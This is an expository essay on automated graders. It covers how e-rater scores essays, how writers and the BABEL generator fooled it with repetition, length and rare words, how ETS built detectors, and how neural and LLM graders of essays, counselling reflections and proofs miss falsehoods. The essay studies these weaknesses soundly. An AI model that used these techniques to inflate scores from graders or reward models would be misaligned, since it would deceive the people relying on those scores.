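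### How e-rater turns features into a score

E-rater measures features of the text that tend to go with good writing, but it does not follow an argument. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version that measures ten such features.

| What e-rater measures | Intended quality |
|---|---|
| Rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Command of written English |
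| Presence of an introduction, thesis, main points, supporting ideas and conclusion | Organisation |
| Average length of those parts | Development |
| Rarity of the words, and their average length (two features) | Vocabulary |
| Overlap of vocabulary with earlier essays on the topic that people marked high or low (two features) | Content |

The engine converts each feature to a *standardised* value *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average essay. It multiplies each *z* by a weight and adds the results. The weights usually come from a regression, which finds the combination closest to human marks, though experts can also set them by hand. The engine then rescales the sum so that its scores have the same average and spread as one human rater's. Across Attali and Burstein's data, human marks averaged 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of 1.31, so an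 essay whose weighted sum is one standard deviation above average scores 3.67 + 1.31 = 4.98.

In e-rater, organisation and development had the largest weights. The two content features together had about 15%, and they compare only vocabulary, so an essay that uses the right words to draw the wrong conclusion loses no marks. E-rater's builders openly chose these features as substitutes for writing quality, whereas a neural network may learn a shortcut without its builders' knowledge. The substitutes work because most candidates write in good faith, and someone who can write long, orderly paragraphs with a wide vocabulary in half an hour usually has something to say as well.

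Length is the most powerful substitute. Attali and Burstein acknowledge that a program that only measured length would agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with one another, and that such a program would clearly not be valid. They tried to make their features fairly independent of length. Later versions define organisation as the logarithm of the number of parts in the essay, and development as the logarithm of their average length. Since

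log(number of parts) + log(average length of a part) = log(length of the essay),

the two features jointly measure length, although the engine weights them separately. For essays by the language model GPT-4o, ETS reports averages of 2.457 and 3.794. Their sum corresponds to about 520 words, and the model had been asked for 500.

Such a score can be about as consistent as the average of two human raters. Attali and Burstein compared the marks of almost 2,000 school students who had each written two essays. The correlation between a student's two scores was 0.59 for e-rater and 0.58 for the human average. This is evidence of reliability, but a word counter would also give consistent scores to a student who habitually writes long essays.

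### Twenty-seven writers try to fool it

ETS itself tested the weakness before it used e-rater on the GRE. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) described the engine to writing experts and students and asked each to write one essay that it would score too high and one that it would score too low. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) report in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, a collection of ETS research, that 27 people wrote 63 essays on four topics. Two trained readers marked every essay without knowing whether it was meant to score too high or too low.

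Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, but only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low did. Among the 26 overrated essays, e-rater's score exceeded the readers' average by half a point in six cases, by one to one and a half points in twelve, and by two or more in eight. The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Other writers combined faulty logic or rambling with relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

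E-rater agreed with the human readers much less on these essays. The two readers' marks correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's correlation with each reader was only about 0.4. E-rater came within a point of human raters about 65% of the time on the essays written to mislead it, compared with 93% on ordinary essays in a related study. The usual agreement figures therefore depend on candidates not trying to exploit the engine.

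Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might fail if it alone scored important tests. ETS then added filters, which it calls advisories, that check for repetition and for essays that share little vocabulary with the question. The filters send these essays to a human instead of scoring them automatically. They target particular tricks, so faulty logic in original sentences would still pass.

### BABEL

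For a more extreme demonstration, Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator in 2014. It writes an essay from one to three keywords. The first version took them four weeks, meeting once a week. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) compares e-rater's features to a home library, whose owner is probably well read, although anyone can buy books by the shelf.

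BABEL generates text from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling sentence patterns and filling their gaps with the keywords, related words and rare long words. The patterns are visible in its essays. One contains the clause "Society will always authenticate curriculum" and another has "Humankind will always encompass money", each followed by "some for" one thing and "others" for a second. The text is mostly grammatical and has paragraphs and linking phrases, but it means nothing. A typical sentence is "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

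All four engines that the group could access gave BABEL essays high scores. These were e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of IntelliMetric called My Access, and EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX. Pearson refused access to its engine, the Intelligent Essay Assessor.

Perelman gives detailed results only for e-rater, which he tested through ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. He submitted 19 pairs of essays, each with one essay arguing a position and one analysing someone else's argument. All 38 scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the engine's limit. To reach that length, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random, so paragraph order evidently mattered little to the score. But he does not give the lengths of the lower-scoring essays,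 so the results do not isolate the effect of length.

E-rater gave these practice scores without a human rater, so they show how the program scores nonsense but not what a GRE candidate would have received for the same text.

### ETS replies with a detector

ETS researchers repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), generating more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 topics from three examinations. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a score of 4 or 5, and none triggered an advisory. The 2016 version, with new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many scores to 3 but left them unchanged on a TOEFL-style task that asks candidates to compare two sources. Cahill and colleagues agree that even the newer scores were much too high.

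They then trained a classifier on e-rater's own features to separate BABEL essays from essays by real candidates with similar e-rater scores. It made no errors on 41,260 test essays. BABEL uses such rare words that its essays' values on one feature do not overlap with those of real candidates' essays. E-rater had treated those values as signs of quality because its formula adds up features without checking whether any human writes that way.

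Next they ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real examinations. The paper says 76 were flagged, but its breakdown by task adds up to 90. Either count is about one essay in 5,000. Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays a mark of 0 or 1 or declared them unscorable, so the detector does almost no harm to honest candidates. The low number of flags also fits ETS's argument that students are unlikely to produce such text in an examination.

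Perelman accepts that students cannot use BABEL in an examination. But he built it to expose flaws in what e-rater rewards, and he argues that a detector for BABEL essays would not fix them. Students can still learn to pad their essays and memorise rare words, and he says test-preparation companies already teach such strategies.

The evidence on that milder strategy is mixed. In an ETS experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, replacing up to 5% of the words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores unchanged. Perelman objects that 5% is very little. But e-rater scored essays from mainland China about 0.6 of a standard deviation higher than human raters did, and ETS researchers suggested that memorised passages from coaching schools might be one reason. Such passages are fluent and well organised but need not answer the question. If that explanation is right, real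 candidates were already benefiting from the weakness that BABEL exploits in a more extreme way.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general test, which represents each word as a list of numbers and averages the similarity between all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays averaged 0.092 to 0.096 on most tasks, compared with 0.114 to 0.135 for real ones. On the task that compares sources, the real essays averaged only 0.103, and the two groups overlapped considerably. The measure could help catch unrelated vocabulary, but rearranging the words doesn't change the average, so the measure cannot detect a bad argument made in the right terms.

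### False and shuffled sentences

Later engines replaced the chosen features with neural networks that learn directly from marked essays. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) examined two of these, SkipFlow and a memory-augmented neural network (MANN). Both were trained on ASAP, a public collection of about 13,000 marked school essays. They agreed closely with human raters, at 0.76 and 0.78 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

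To find out which words produced a score, the researchers used a method called *integrated gradients*. It starts from a blank input *b* and moves in small steps towards the essay *x*, recording at each step how strongly the score *F* responds to each part of the input:

credit of part *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the blank input to 1 at the full essay. The credits add up to the essay's score minus the blank input's score. The researchers treat the blank input's score as zero, so each word's credit is a positive or negative share of the essay's mark.

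For the test of truth, they used 100 essays per topic to which earlier researchers had added false statements, such as the claim that the world is flat. The credit a false statement received depended heavily on its position. When it came at the beginning, about 70% of its words ranked in the top fifth of the essay's words by credit, compared with about 30% when it came at the end. The share expected by chance is 20%.

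Parekh and colleagues conclude that adding falsehoods raises scores, but the paper supports this with only one scored example. SkipFlow's score for that essay rose from 24 to 25 out of 30, while MANN's stayed at 18. The credits don't show that falsehood raises scores either, because every mark has to be credited to some of the words. Adding true sentences of the same length in the same places would have provided the missing comparison. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the scorers did not lower the mark because the statements were false.

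Tests that changed the order of sentences or words gave clearer results. Shuffling an essay's sentences changed scores by about 10% for SkipFlow and 2% for MANN. Shuffling every word, which destroys grammar as well as argument, changed them by only about 7% and 1%. SkipFlow's designers intended it to measure coherence, but it based its scores almost entirely on the first 30% of an essay. Shuffling may therefore have affected its scores mainly by changing which words came first.

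The researchers also reduced an essay to the 40% of its words with the most credit. SkipFlow gave this fragment 21 out of 30, one point more than the original, and MANN gave both versions 18. The researchers call this pattern "word-soup" scoring. When they deleted the 20% of words with the least credit from other essays, the essays that lost marks typically lost about 1% of the score range.

Parekh and colleagues cite earlier tests in which automatic scorers also gave high marks to essays with irrelevant speeches inserted. In their own experiment, one nonsense essay from BABEL scored 22 out of 30 with SkipFlow and 18 with MANN, even though MANN gave negative credit to rare words such as "legerdemain" and positive credit to common ones. This complicates Perelman's account, since neural scorers can evidently accept nonsense without favoring long words as e-rater does.

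### Language models as scorers and as writers

Large language models can score essays when prompted, and can in principle detect a failed argument. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, compared marks by GPT-3.5 and Llama models with the human marks in ASAP. The models generally gave lower marks than the human raters, and the two sets of marks correlated poorly, although Llama 3 did better than its predecessor. The models reliably detected spelling and grammar mistakes and seemed to deduct marks for them. Human raters tended to reward longer essays with more linking words, regardless of the number of mistakes.

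A model that grades harshly may still miss false claims. If it deducts marks mainly for spelling and grammar, a polished essay with invented evidence will lose few marks.

These models are now obsolete, and researchers have tested many others since. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) synthesizes this work, citing studies of essays by English learners, secondary-school students and applicants to veterinary schools. Agreement on such essays does not show whether a model marks down fluent essays with false or empty content, because few students write essays that are both polished and empty. E-rater's scores, for example, agreed well with human raters' scores on ordinary essays, but it still gave a BABEL essay a 6.

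A model from 2026 would almost certainly recognise a BABEL essay as gibberish, since such models can follow difficult mathematical arguments. A plausible essay with a made-up statistic is harder to grade. The grader has to check the facts, from its training or an outside source, and then determine how many marks to deduct for an error under a marking scheme that may not mention accuracy. Researchers could test this directly by giving the grader pairs of essays that differ only in whether the evidence is true or the reasoning is valid, and comparing the marks.

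Unlike BABEL, language models have made polished, shallow essays common. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models write 200 GRE essays each. Professional GRE raters marked them without knowing that a machine had written any, and e-rater scored them too. The table shows the average marks for five of the models.

| Writer | Human raters | E-rater | Difference |
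|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 13B (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave essays from all ten models higher average marks than human raters did. In the most striking case, the oldest Llama model, human raters gave 78% of the essays a score of 2 or less, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them 4 or more. Zhong and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the essays' almost faultless language and to their shallow meaning, which the human raters noticed.

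In *AI-assisted Writing*, an article for ETS published in June, Hao (2026) accepted that e-rater inflates the scores of such essays but denied that this makes it flawed. Hao argues that e-rater learned from human writing, in which good language usually accompanies good reasoning, and that AI has weakened that link. Hao adds that the problem mainly concerns unsupervised assignments, since examination centres can keep AI tools out. This is a fair defence of e-rater's use in supervised tests, but Hao also concedes that e-rater infers reasoning from language. That inference was already failing in 2001 for the writers who set out to fool e-rater.

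### When a second human reads the essay

Large testing programmes limit these errors by pairing the engine with a human rater. ETS (2013) wrote that machines cannot simply replace human raters, because the two have different strengths and limitations. There are two main ways to combine the human and machine scores.

In *check scoring*, the machine's score is used only to check the human mark. According to the collection by Wendler and Bridgeman, the GRE used the following rule in 2014. If the human mark and the e-rater score differ by no more than half a point, the human mark stands. If they differ by more, a second human reads the essay and the final mark is the average of the two human marks. If the two human marks are more than a point apart, a third human reads it. In one chapter, the rule is instead that a second human reads the essay whenever the first human mark differs from the rounded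 e-rater score. Since human marks are whole numbers, this is practically the same rule.

In *contributory scoring*, the machine's score counts towards the result. Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for using it on the GRE. By 2020, according to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two "closely agree", and the average of two human scores otherwise. Inspira Advantage (2026), an admissions consultancy, describes the same procedure.

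ETS originally kept e-rater's scores out of the average because they differed from human marks for some groups, such as candidates in China, and averaging would have carried part of that difference into those candidates' results. ETS chose the half-point limit because it removed the group differences of concern. But with that limit, about 41% of essays arguing a position and 47% of essays analysing an argument would still need more than one human reading.

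A long, fluent essay that rests on invented statistics might deserve a 3 but get a 4.8 from E-rater. The table shows how both methods would handle this essay, assuming that "closely agree" also means within half a point.

| First human | Gap to e-rater | Second human | Check scoring | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, having noticed the problem | 1.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, having noticed the problem | 1.8 | 4, partly persuaded | 3.5 | 3.5 |
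| 5, impressed by the style | 0.2 | not called | 5 | 4.9 |

The rule works well if both human raters notice the problem. It also catches mistakes, such as a tired rater giving a 3 to a sound essay that e-rater scores at 4.8. But when e-rater scores a flawed essay too highly, the rule sends a careful rater's low mark for review and accepts a careless rater's high mark because it agrees with e-rater's.

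A little algebra shows why. Let *q* be the mark that the essay deserves and *b* an error that people and the engine share, such as overrating length. Let *u* and *v* be the separate errors of the human and the machine. Then

human mark = *q* + *b* + *u*
machine score = *q* + *b* + *v*
difference = *u* − *v*

The shared error *b* cancels out of the difference between the two marks, so no limit on that difference can detect it. Averaging the marks gives *q* + *b* + (*u* + *v*)/2, which reduces the separate errors *u* and *v* when they are independent but leaves *b* unchanged. A second human helps only if that person does not share the error.

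Human raters and e-rater mostly make different errors on nonsense and weak AI-written essays, so the rule of sending an essay to a second human when their scores disagree works well. Human raters gave 39% of GPT-4o's essays 4 or less, and e-rater gave none below 5. At least 39% would therefore have gone to a second human under the version of the rule that compares the human mark with e-rater's rounded score. By the same reasoning, at least 77% of the 2023 Llama model's essays would have too. Of the 26 essays that fooled e-rater in 2001, the 20 with a gap of a point or more between the human and e-rater scores would probably also have gone to a second human.

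There is also good evidence that human and machine graders share errors. Wendler and Bridgeman's collection reports that, on 113 GRE topics that ask for a position on an issue, a version of e-rater without any content features correlated with the first human's marks at 0.79, while a second human's marks correlated with them at 0.74. Adding the content features raised e-rater's correlation to 0.80. The ETS researchers concluded that human raters had not given content much weight in these tests. That may go too far, since the content features measure only vocabulary, and good reasoning may go along with good form. But the result shows that e-rater can predict human marks without any information about what an essay claims.

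On topics that ask candidates to analyse an argument, content features raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.79, the same as the second human rater's. Human raters may pay more attention to content on these topics, so less of the error would be shared.

A second human rater still seems more useful than the machine. In an early ETS study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, one human's GRE essay marks correlated at 0.31 with marks for the students' coursework. Adding e-rater raised this to 0.33, and adding a second human raised it to 0.38. Trained essay raters had also marked the coursework, so part of the second human's advantage could come from habits that raters share.

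Closer agreement between the engine and human raters would save money by reducing the number of second readings. It would save just as much if the engine had learned the raters' bad habits, but a second person would then have fewer chances to notice the invented statistics.

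## Large language models as graders of counselling

Scorers such as PAIR and e-rater respond only to differences captured by their features or training examples. A prompted grader may have an advantage because it reads the client's words together with the counsellor's response, and its instructions can name any fault, including a false statement about the client.

In early tests, GPT-3.5 and two other prompted graders did worse than PAIR on PAIR's data. But PAIR had been trained on responses by the same writers, and the labels recorded only the type of each response, so the comparison provides little evidence about which grader would catch a false response.

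A grade can describe a response's type, its coherence or its accuracy about the client. The false reflection about the mother's recovery from cancer is still a complex reflection, so a grader could label every type correctly and still accept it. Validation studies focus mostly on type, which is the easiest of the three to compare with human labels.

### GPT-4 and 610 reflections

While developing a chatbot to help people stop smoking, Brown, Dong and colleagues at the University of Toronto used GPT-4 both to write reflections and to grade them (*Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections*, 2024). GPT-4 wrote a simple and a complex reflection for each of 4,194 answers that smokers had given to an earlier chatbot, and the group trained four sizes of the much smaller GPT-2 to imitate these reflections. GPT-4 then graded the output of all five models,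 first checking whether each reflection met the standards of motivational interviewing and then labelling those that did as simple or complex.

To check these grades, the group drew 61 simple and 61 complex reflections from each model, 610 in total. Three reviewers judged each one by majority vote. They had read the standard textbook and taken coursework but were not counsellors. The table gives the kappa between GPT-4 and the majority vote.

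| Decision | Simple reflections | Complex reflections | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or not | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Simple or complex | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The paper's abstract cites the 0.66 as evidence that GPT-4 can help evaluate quality, but that figure measures agreement on type. Agreement on whether a reflection was acceptable was 0.54, which is usually classed as only "moderate".

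Brown and colleagues do not print the underlying counts, but their acceptance rates, precision and recall imply roughly these.

| | GPT-4 accepts | GPT-4 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 527 | 37 | 564 |
| People reject | 18 | 28 | 46 |

GPT-4 therefore accepted about 39% of the reflections that people rejected. The estimate is rough, because these counts would give a kappa of 0.46 instead of the reported 0.54. Precision was still 97%, because people accepted 92% of all the reflections. PAIR also had high precision and a false-positive rate of about a third in its classroom results. The two false-positive rates come from different kinds of text, so they cannot be used to rank the graders, but GPT-4's rate is not evidence that prompting had solved the problem.

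GPT-4 was stricter than people on complex reflections, accepting a smaller share for all five models. The largest gap was for the second-largest GPT-2 (86% against 97%). On simple reflections, it was much stricter with the smallest GPT-2 (76% against 90%) and one to four points more lenient with the other three GPT-2 sizes. The human percentages are based on 61 reflections each and GPT-4's on 1,201, so only the largest gaps mean much. GPT-4 was also less likely to call a reflection complex. Of the acceptable reflections that the models had written as complex, it labelled about 75% as complex, while people labelled between 83% and 95% that way.

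A model that grades its own writing might favour it. The study found no sign of this, since GPT-4 accepted 98% to 99% of its own reflections and people accepted all 122 in their sample. But the test was weak, because people found none that GPT-4 should have rejected. The other 488 reflections came from models trained to imitate GPT-4, so the study does not show how GPT-4 would grade a human counsellor's reflections.

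### Labelling every statement in a session

*Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended prompted grading to whole conversations. Its system, AutoMISC, splits each turn into separate thoughts and labels each one using the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, which has 19 codes for counsellors and 17 for clients. The language model first picks a broad group, such as questions or simple reflections, and then a specific code within it. It also reads several earlier turns, partly because the code for advice depends on whether the client has agreed to hear it.

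Four students labelled the test conversations. They had no formal training in motivational interviewing, but they practised on transcripts and resolved their disagreements in a meeting with expert clinicians. The first ten conversations were between smokers and a chatbot. The second ten were recordings of people counselling other people, chosen to include both good and poor counselling. The table shows the accuracy of the best version, which used GPT-4.1.

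| | Chatbot sessions (821 statements) | Human counselling (1,924 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor, broad group | 82% | 70% |
| Counsellor, specific code | 68% | 46% |
| Client, broad group | 88% | 85% |
| Client, specific code | 76% | 80% |
| Students' own agreement on specific counsellor codes (kappa) | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The chatbot results are probably too favourable, because the group refined the instructions and chose the best of many settings using the same 821 statements. The drop to 46% may be partly due to interruptions and transcription errors in the recorded sessions. The students also agreed less with one another, so some of the apparent mistakes may be theirs.

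Some of AutoMISC's errors would matter a great deal in a training tool. The students labelled 107 of the human counsellors' statements as contrary to motivational interviewing, including warnings, confrontations and unrequested advice. AutoMISC put 59 of these in the right group and 24 in the two groups that contain reflections, praise and sympathy. Confrontations by definition argue with, blame or correct the client, but AutoMISC labelled five of the 15 as simple reflections.

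### A trained classifier that narrows the choice

Another way to improve a prompted grader is to give it fewer labels to choose from. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *CAMI*, built an automated counsellor and needed to label its statements to evaluate it. GPT-4o alone was right only 53.6% of the time on one set of human-labelled conversations and 47.2% on another. A small classifier trained on labelled posts from support forums reached 56.2%, but the correct label was among its five most likely choices 89.3% of the time. The researchers therefore had the classifier propose five labels and GPT-4o pick one, which raised accuracy to 72.8%.

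If these figures come from the same test examples, GPT-4o chose the right label in about 81% of the cases where that label was available (72.8 / 89.3). In about a tenth of all cases, the right label was unavailable, so GPT-4o could not choose it. In AutoMISC, GPT-4.1 was also more accurate when the choice was narrowed first. With three earlier turns as context, it labelled 68% of the chatbot's statements correctly in two steps, compared with 60% when it chose from all 19 codes at once.

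The combination still mislabels more than a quarter of statements. Both of its steps classify the kind of statement the counsellor made, so a more accurate label does not show whether the statement was true.

### How wrong labels can give the right total

Evaluators often summarise a session with a few numbers. A common one is the ratio of reflections to questions. The MITI manual lists a ratio of 1 as fair and 2 as good, because a counsellor who mostly asks questions is doing little reflective listening.

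A total can be right even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. If a grader misses some reflections and wrongly labels other statements as reflections, then

counted reflections = true reflections − missed + wrongly added.

When the last two numbers are similar, they cancel out. This happens in the published tables that compare AutoMISC's labels with the students'. The counts below are the total labels for each set of ten sessions.

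| | Human counselling: students | Human counselling: AutoMISC | Chatbot: students | Chatbot: AutoMISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections | 222 | 247 | 176 | 151 |
| Questions | 222 | 235 | 154 | 157 |
| Reflections per question | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| Complex share of reflections | 38% | 10% | 24% | 38% |

For the human counsellors, AutoMISC's ratio almost exactly matches the students'. Yet AutoMISC missed 27 of the 222 reflections and counted as reflections 52 statements that the students had labelled as something else. It also confused simple and complex reflections, which does not affect the ratio. It labelled only 10 of the 85 complex reflections correctly and called 59 simple.

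The last row is more worrying because the errors run in opposite directions. The human counsellors used a larger share of complex reflections than the chatbot according to the students' labels, but a much smaller share according to AutoMISC's. Someone using AutoMISC to compare the two would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot listened with more depth. One possible reason is that the chatbot wrote in polished sentences while the counsellors spoke in fragments, and AutoMISC counted the polish as added meaning. This is a guess, because the students' labels for the human sessions were less reliable and the two sets of conversations differ in other ways.

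Session totals can still be useful. Ali and colleagues calculated the share of each counsellor's behaviour that was consistent with motivational interviewing in 258 sessions, and used it to predict whether experts had rated the session as high or low quality. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions from the ratio of reflections to questions. Errors on single statements matter less in an average if they are much the same for every counsellor. The comparison between the chatbot and the human counsellors fails because the errors differ between them.

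A good ratio may also be a poor guide to what happens to the client. In 106 chatbot sessions, the ratio was only weakly correlated with the change in smokers' confidence that they could quit, measured a week later. The correlation was 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A measure of how far the client's language moved towards change during the session had a stronger correlation, at 0.28. This is some evidence that AutoMISC's client labels capture something real, though the participants were paid and may have reported more confidence than they felt.

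### Expert totals without expert counselling

Correct labels would not entirely solve the problem. In the benchmark by Jha and colleagues, people coded the sessions, so the scores contain no errors from an automatic grader. The three language models tested on real sessions produced from 2.8 to 8.7 reflections per question, while the addiction psychiatrist produced 1.2. By the manual's thresholds, the models were good and the psychiatrist was only fair. Jha and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact of the measurement, because a simple "yeah" earns no credit under the scheme even though it can be more natural and helpful than a complex reflection.

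In that benchmark, the two human coders' intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on numerical scores where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for complex reflections and 0.90 for empathy, but only 0.42 for attempts to seek the client's collaboration, which were rare. These figures appear to compare scores and counts for whole sessions. Two coders can agree that a session contains ten complex reflections without having marked the same ten statements, so the 0.94 is weak evidence of how reliably people judge a single reflection.

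CAMI's evaluation shows how far totals can diverge from quality. The table compares the GPT-4o version of CAMI, in conversations with simulated clients, with human counsellors in high- and low-quality sessions. The classifier and GPT-4o together produced the labels.

| | Expert threshold | CAMI | Good human sessions | Poor human sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | above 2 | 0.56 | 1.28 | 0.34 |
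| Open questions, as a share of all questions | above 70% | 99% | 52% | 16% |
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | above 50% | 57% | 51% | 14% |
| Statements consistent with the method | above 90% | 97% | 82% | 41% |
| Counsellor's share of the talking | below 50% | 35% | 53% | 60% |

CAMI meets the expert threshold on four of the five totals, while the good human sessions meet it on one. The third row counts paraphrases and summaries as complex, so it may not match the MITI's definition. But when three of the paper's co-authors rated whole sessions, they rated the good human counsellors above CAMI on every measure. Two were counselling experts and the third was a student with peer support experience.

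The raters explained part of the difference. They criticised CAMI for asking too many questions, which shows in its low ratio of reflections to questions. They also noted that it kept reflecting the positive side of the client's harmful behaviour. A counsellor who repeatedly brings up what the client enjoys about drinking may strengthen the client's reasons to continue. Each of those reflections could be accurate, well phrased and correctly labelled, and would therefore improve CAMI's totals.

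### Where GPT-4o and the raters differed

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate whole transcripts on the four overall scales of the MITI, each from 1 to 5. The three human raters used the same scales.

| | Raters: good human | Raters: CAMI | Raters: poor human | GPT-4o: good human | GPT-4o: CAMI | GPT-4o: poor human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging talk of change | 4.06 | 3.68 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 2.62 | 2.43 |
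| Not dwelling on reasons against change | 3.90 | 3.32 | 1.74 | 2.88 | 2.86 | 2.47 |
| Partnership | 4.26 | 3.90 | 1.46 | 2.97 | 2.58 | 2.26 |
| Empathy | 4.26 | 4.00 | 1.38 | 3.49 | 3.37 | 2.45 |

GPT-4o ranked the three kinds of session in the same order as the raters did but used much less of the scale. The raters scored good human counselling more than two points above poor human counselling on every measure, while GPT-4o's gap was about one point on empathy and less on the other measures. GPT-4o scored good sessions lower than the raters did and poor sessions higher, so a threshold that flagged scores below 2 would have caught the average poor session with the raters' scores but missed it with GPT-4o's.

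In the second row, which measures how well counsellors avoid dwelling on reasons against change, the raters put CAMI 0.58 points behind the good human counsellors, while GPT-4o put it only 0.02 behind. GPT-4o may have overlooked the habit that the raters criticised. The evidence is thin, because the raters judged sessions for only five client profiles and GPT-4o judged many more, so the two sets of averages cover different conversations. GPT-4o was also the model behind both the counsellor and the simulated client, and the study has no independent model grader to show whether this affected its scores.

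This is only an indirect check on the model's grades. In a direct check, clinicians would review individual grades and mark where the model had accepted dangerous advice, missed a sign of risk or praised a response that would harm the client. None of these validation studies did that, though clinicians helped Brown and colleagues word the instructions and helped Ali's students settle their labels.

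### Newer models, noisy labels

Agreement with human ratings varied little between older and newer models in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026). Six models, ranging from the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, received the same instructions for rating psychotherapy transcripts on empathy, reflection, rapport, self-disclosure and emotion. Their overall intraclass correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.80.

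Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends more on the instructions than on the model. The human ratings may be at least as important. For reflection, three trained students labelled 50 responses, and the reliability of their combined judgement was 0.65. By the standard formula, the reliability of a single student is then

0.65 / (3 − 2 × 0.65) ≈ 0.38.

GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the students was 0.66, about the same as the students' combined reliability. With labels this noisy, even a perfect grader would appear to make many mistakes, so the test could not show much improvement. Chen and colleagues add that their raters were not clinicians and that the results do not show agreement with expert clinical judgement. They also note that, by convention, measures used for clinical decisions should exceed 0.75, and several of theirs do not.

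### Truth to the client

The instructions in these studies did little to test whether a response was true to the client. Brown and colleagues told GPT-4 to reject reflections that exaggerated or understated the client's sentiment, which covers part of the problem. Their rule about factual errors applied only to facts about smoking. AutoMISC defines reflections by how much meaning the counsellor adds, not by whether the client would recognise that meaning. Chen and colleagues came closest, with a definition that mentions staying in line with what the client said. But their grader returned a single label, "reflection" or "non-reflection", so it could not record that a response had the right form and the wrong content.

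Coherence has also not been tested separately. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had asked people about coherence and accuracy, whereas they themselves judged adherence to the method. They planned to add such criteria later. Without them, a kappa of 0.54 cannot show whether GPT-4's mistakes were mostly about tone, logic or fact.

A real session in the benchmark by Jha and colleagues shows why truth is hard to grade. A client whose father drank heavily said that he neither smoked nor drank until he graduated, and that he was "more into sports". The psychiatrist replied "Okay." All three language models answered that the client had deliberately chosen to avoid alcohol, and two described this as a choice to be different from his father. That may be a perceptive guess, since the client had just said how much his father's drinking upset him, but it may also be wrong, because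 the only reason he gave was sport. The coding scheme counts it as a complex reflection whether or not it is true.

Only the client could settle the matter, and he never saw the models' replies. A grader can only separate what the client said from what the counsellor inferred and flag any inference that conflicts with the transcript. It should let the guess about the father stand as unconfirmed but reject a claim that the client drank at school. Current models can very probably follow a short conversation well enough to do this. These studies did not measure whether they do it reliably, because none of them asked the grader to make these checks or gave it reflections with known errors to find.

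## Large language models as graders of mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof, unlike a guess about a client's motives, either establishes its conclusion or doesn't, and trained readers can usually determine which. Researchers can therefore measure how often a grader accepts a wrong proof that sounds expert.

### How markers award points

A proof is a chain of statements. Each follows from the problem's assumptions, a known theorem or an earlier statement, and the last is what the problem asked for. Mathematicians mostly write proofs in *natural language*, meaning ordinary sentences mixed with formulas, and skip steps they expect readers to fill in. A marker has to decide whether a skipped step is routine or contains the real difficulty.

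The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its American counterpart, the USAMO, award 0 to 7 points per problem. A *marking scheme* divides the points among the main steps. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a scheme for a USAMO problem about polynomials. It gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later steps. A flaw in the last step caps the mark at 5, and merely stating theorems earns nothing. Markers also credit valid arguments that use a different approach.

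### One false step

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, quote part of a flawed proof by the language model DeepSeek-R1. It concerns positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* whose product is 1, and it concludes that

(*a*+*b*)/(*a*+*b*+1) + (*b*+*c*)/(*b*+*c*+1) + (*c*+*a*)/(*c*+*a*+1) ≥ 2.

With the routine steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. The average of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so *a* + *b* + 1 ≥ 3(*ab*)^(1/3).
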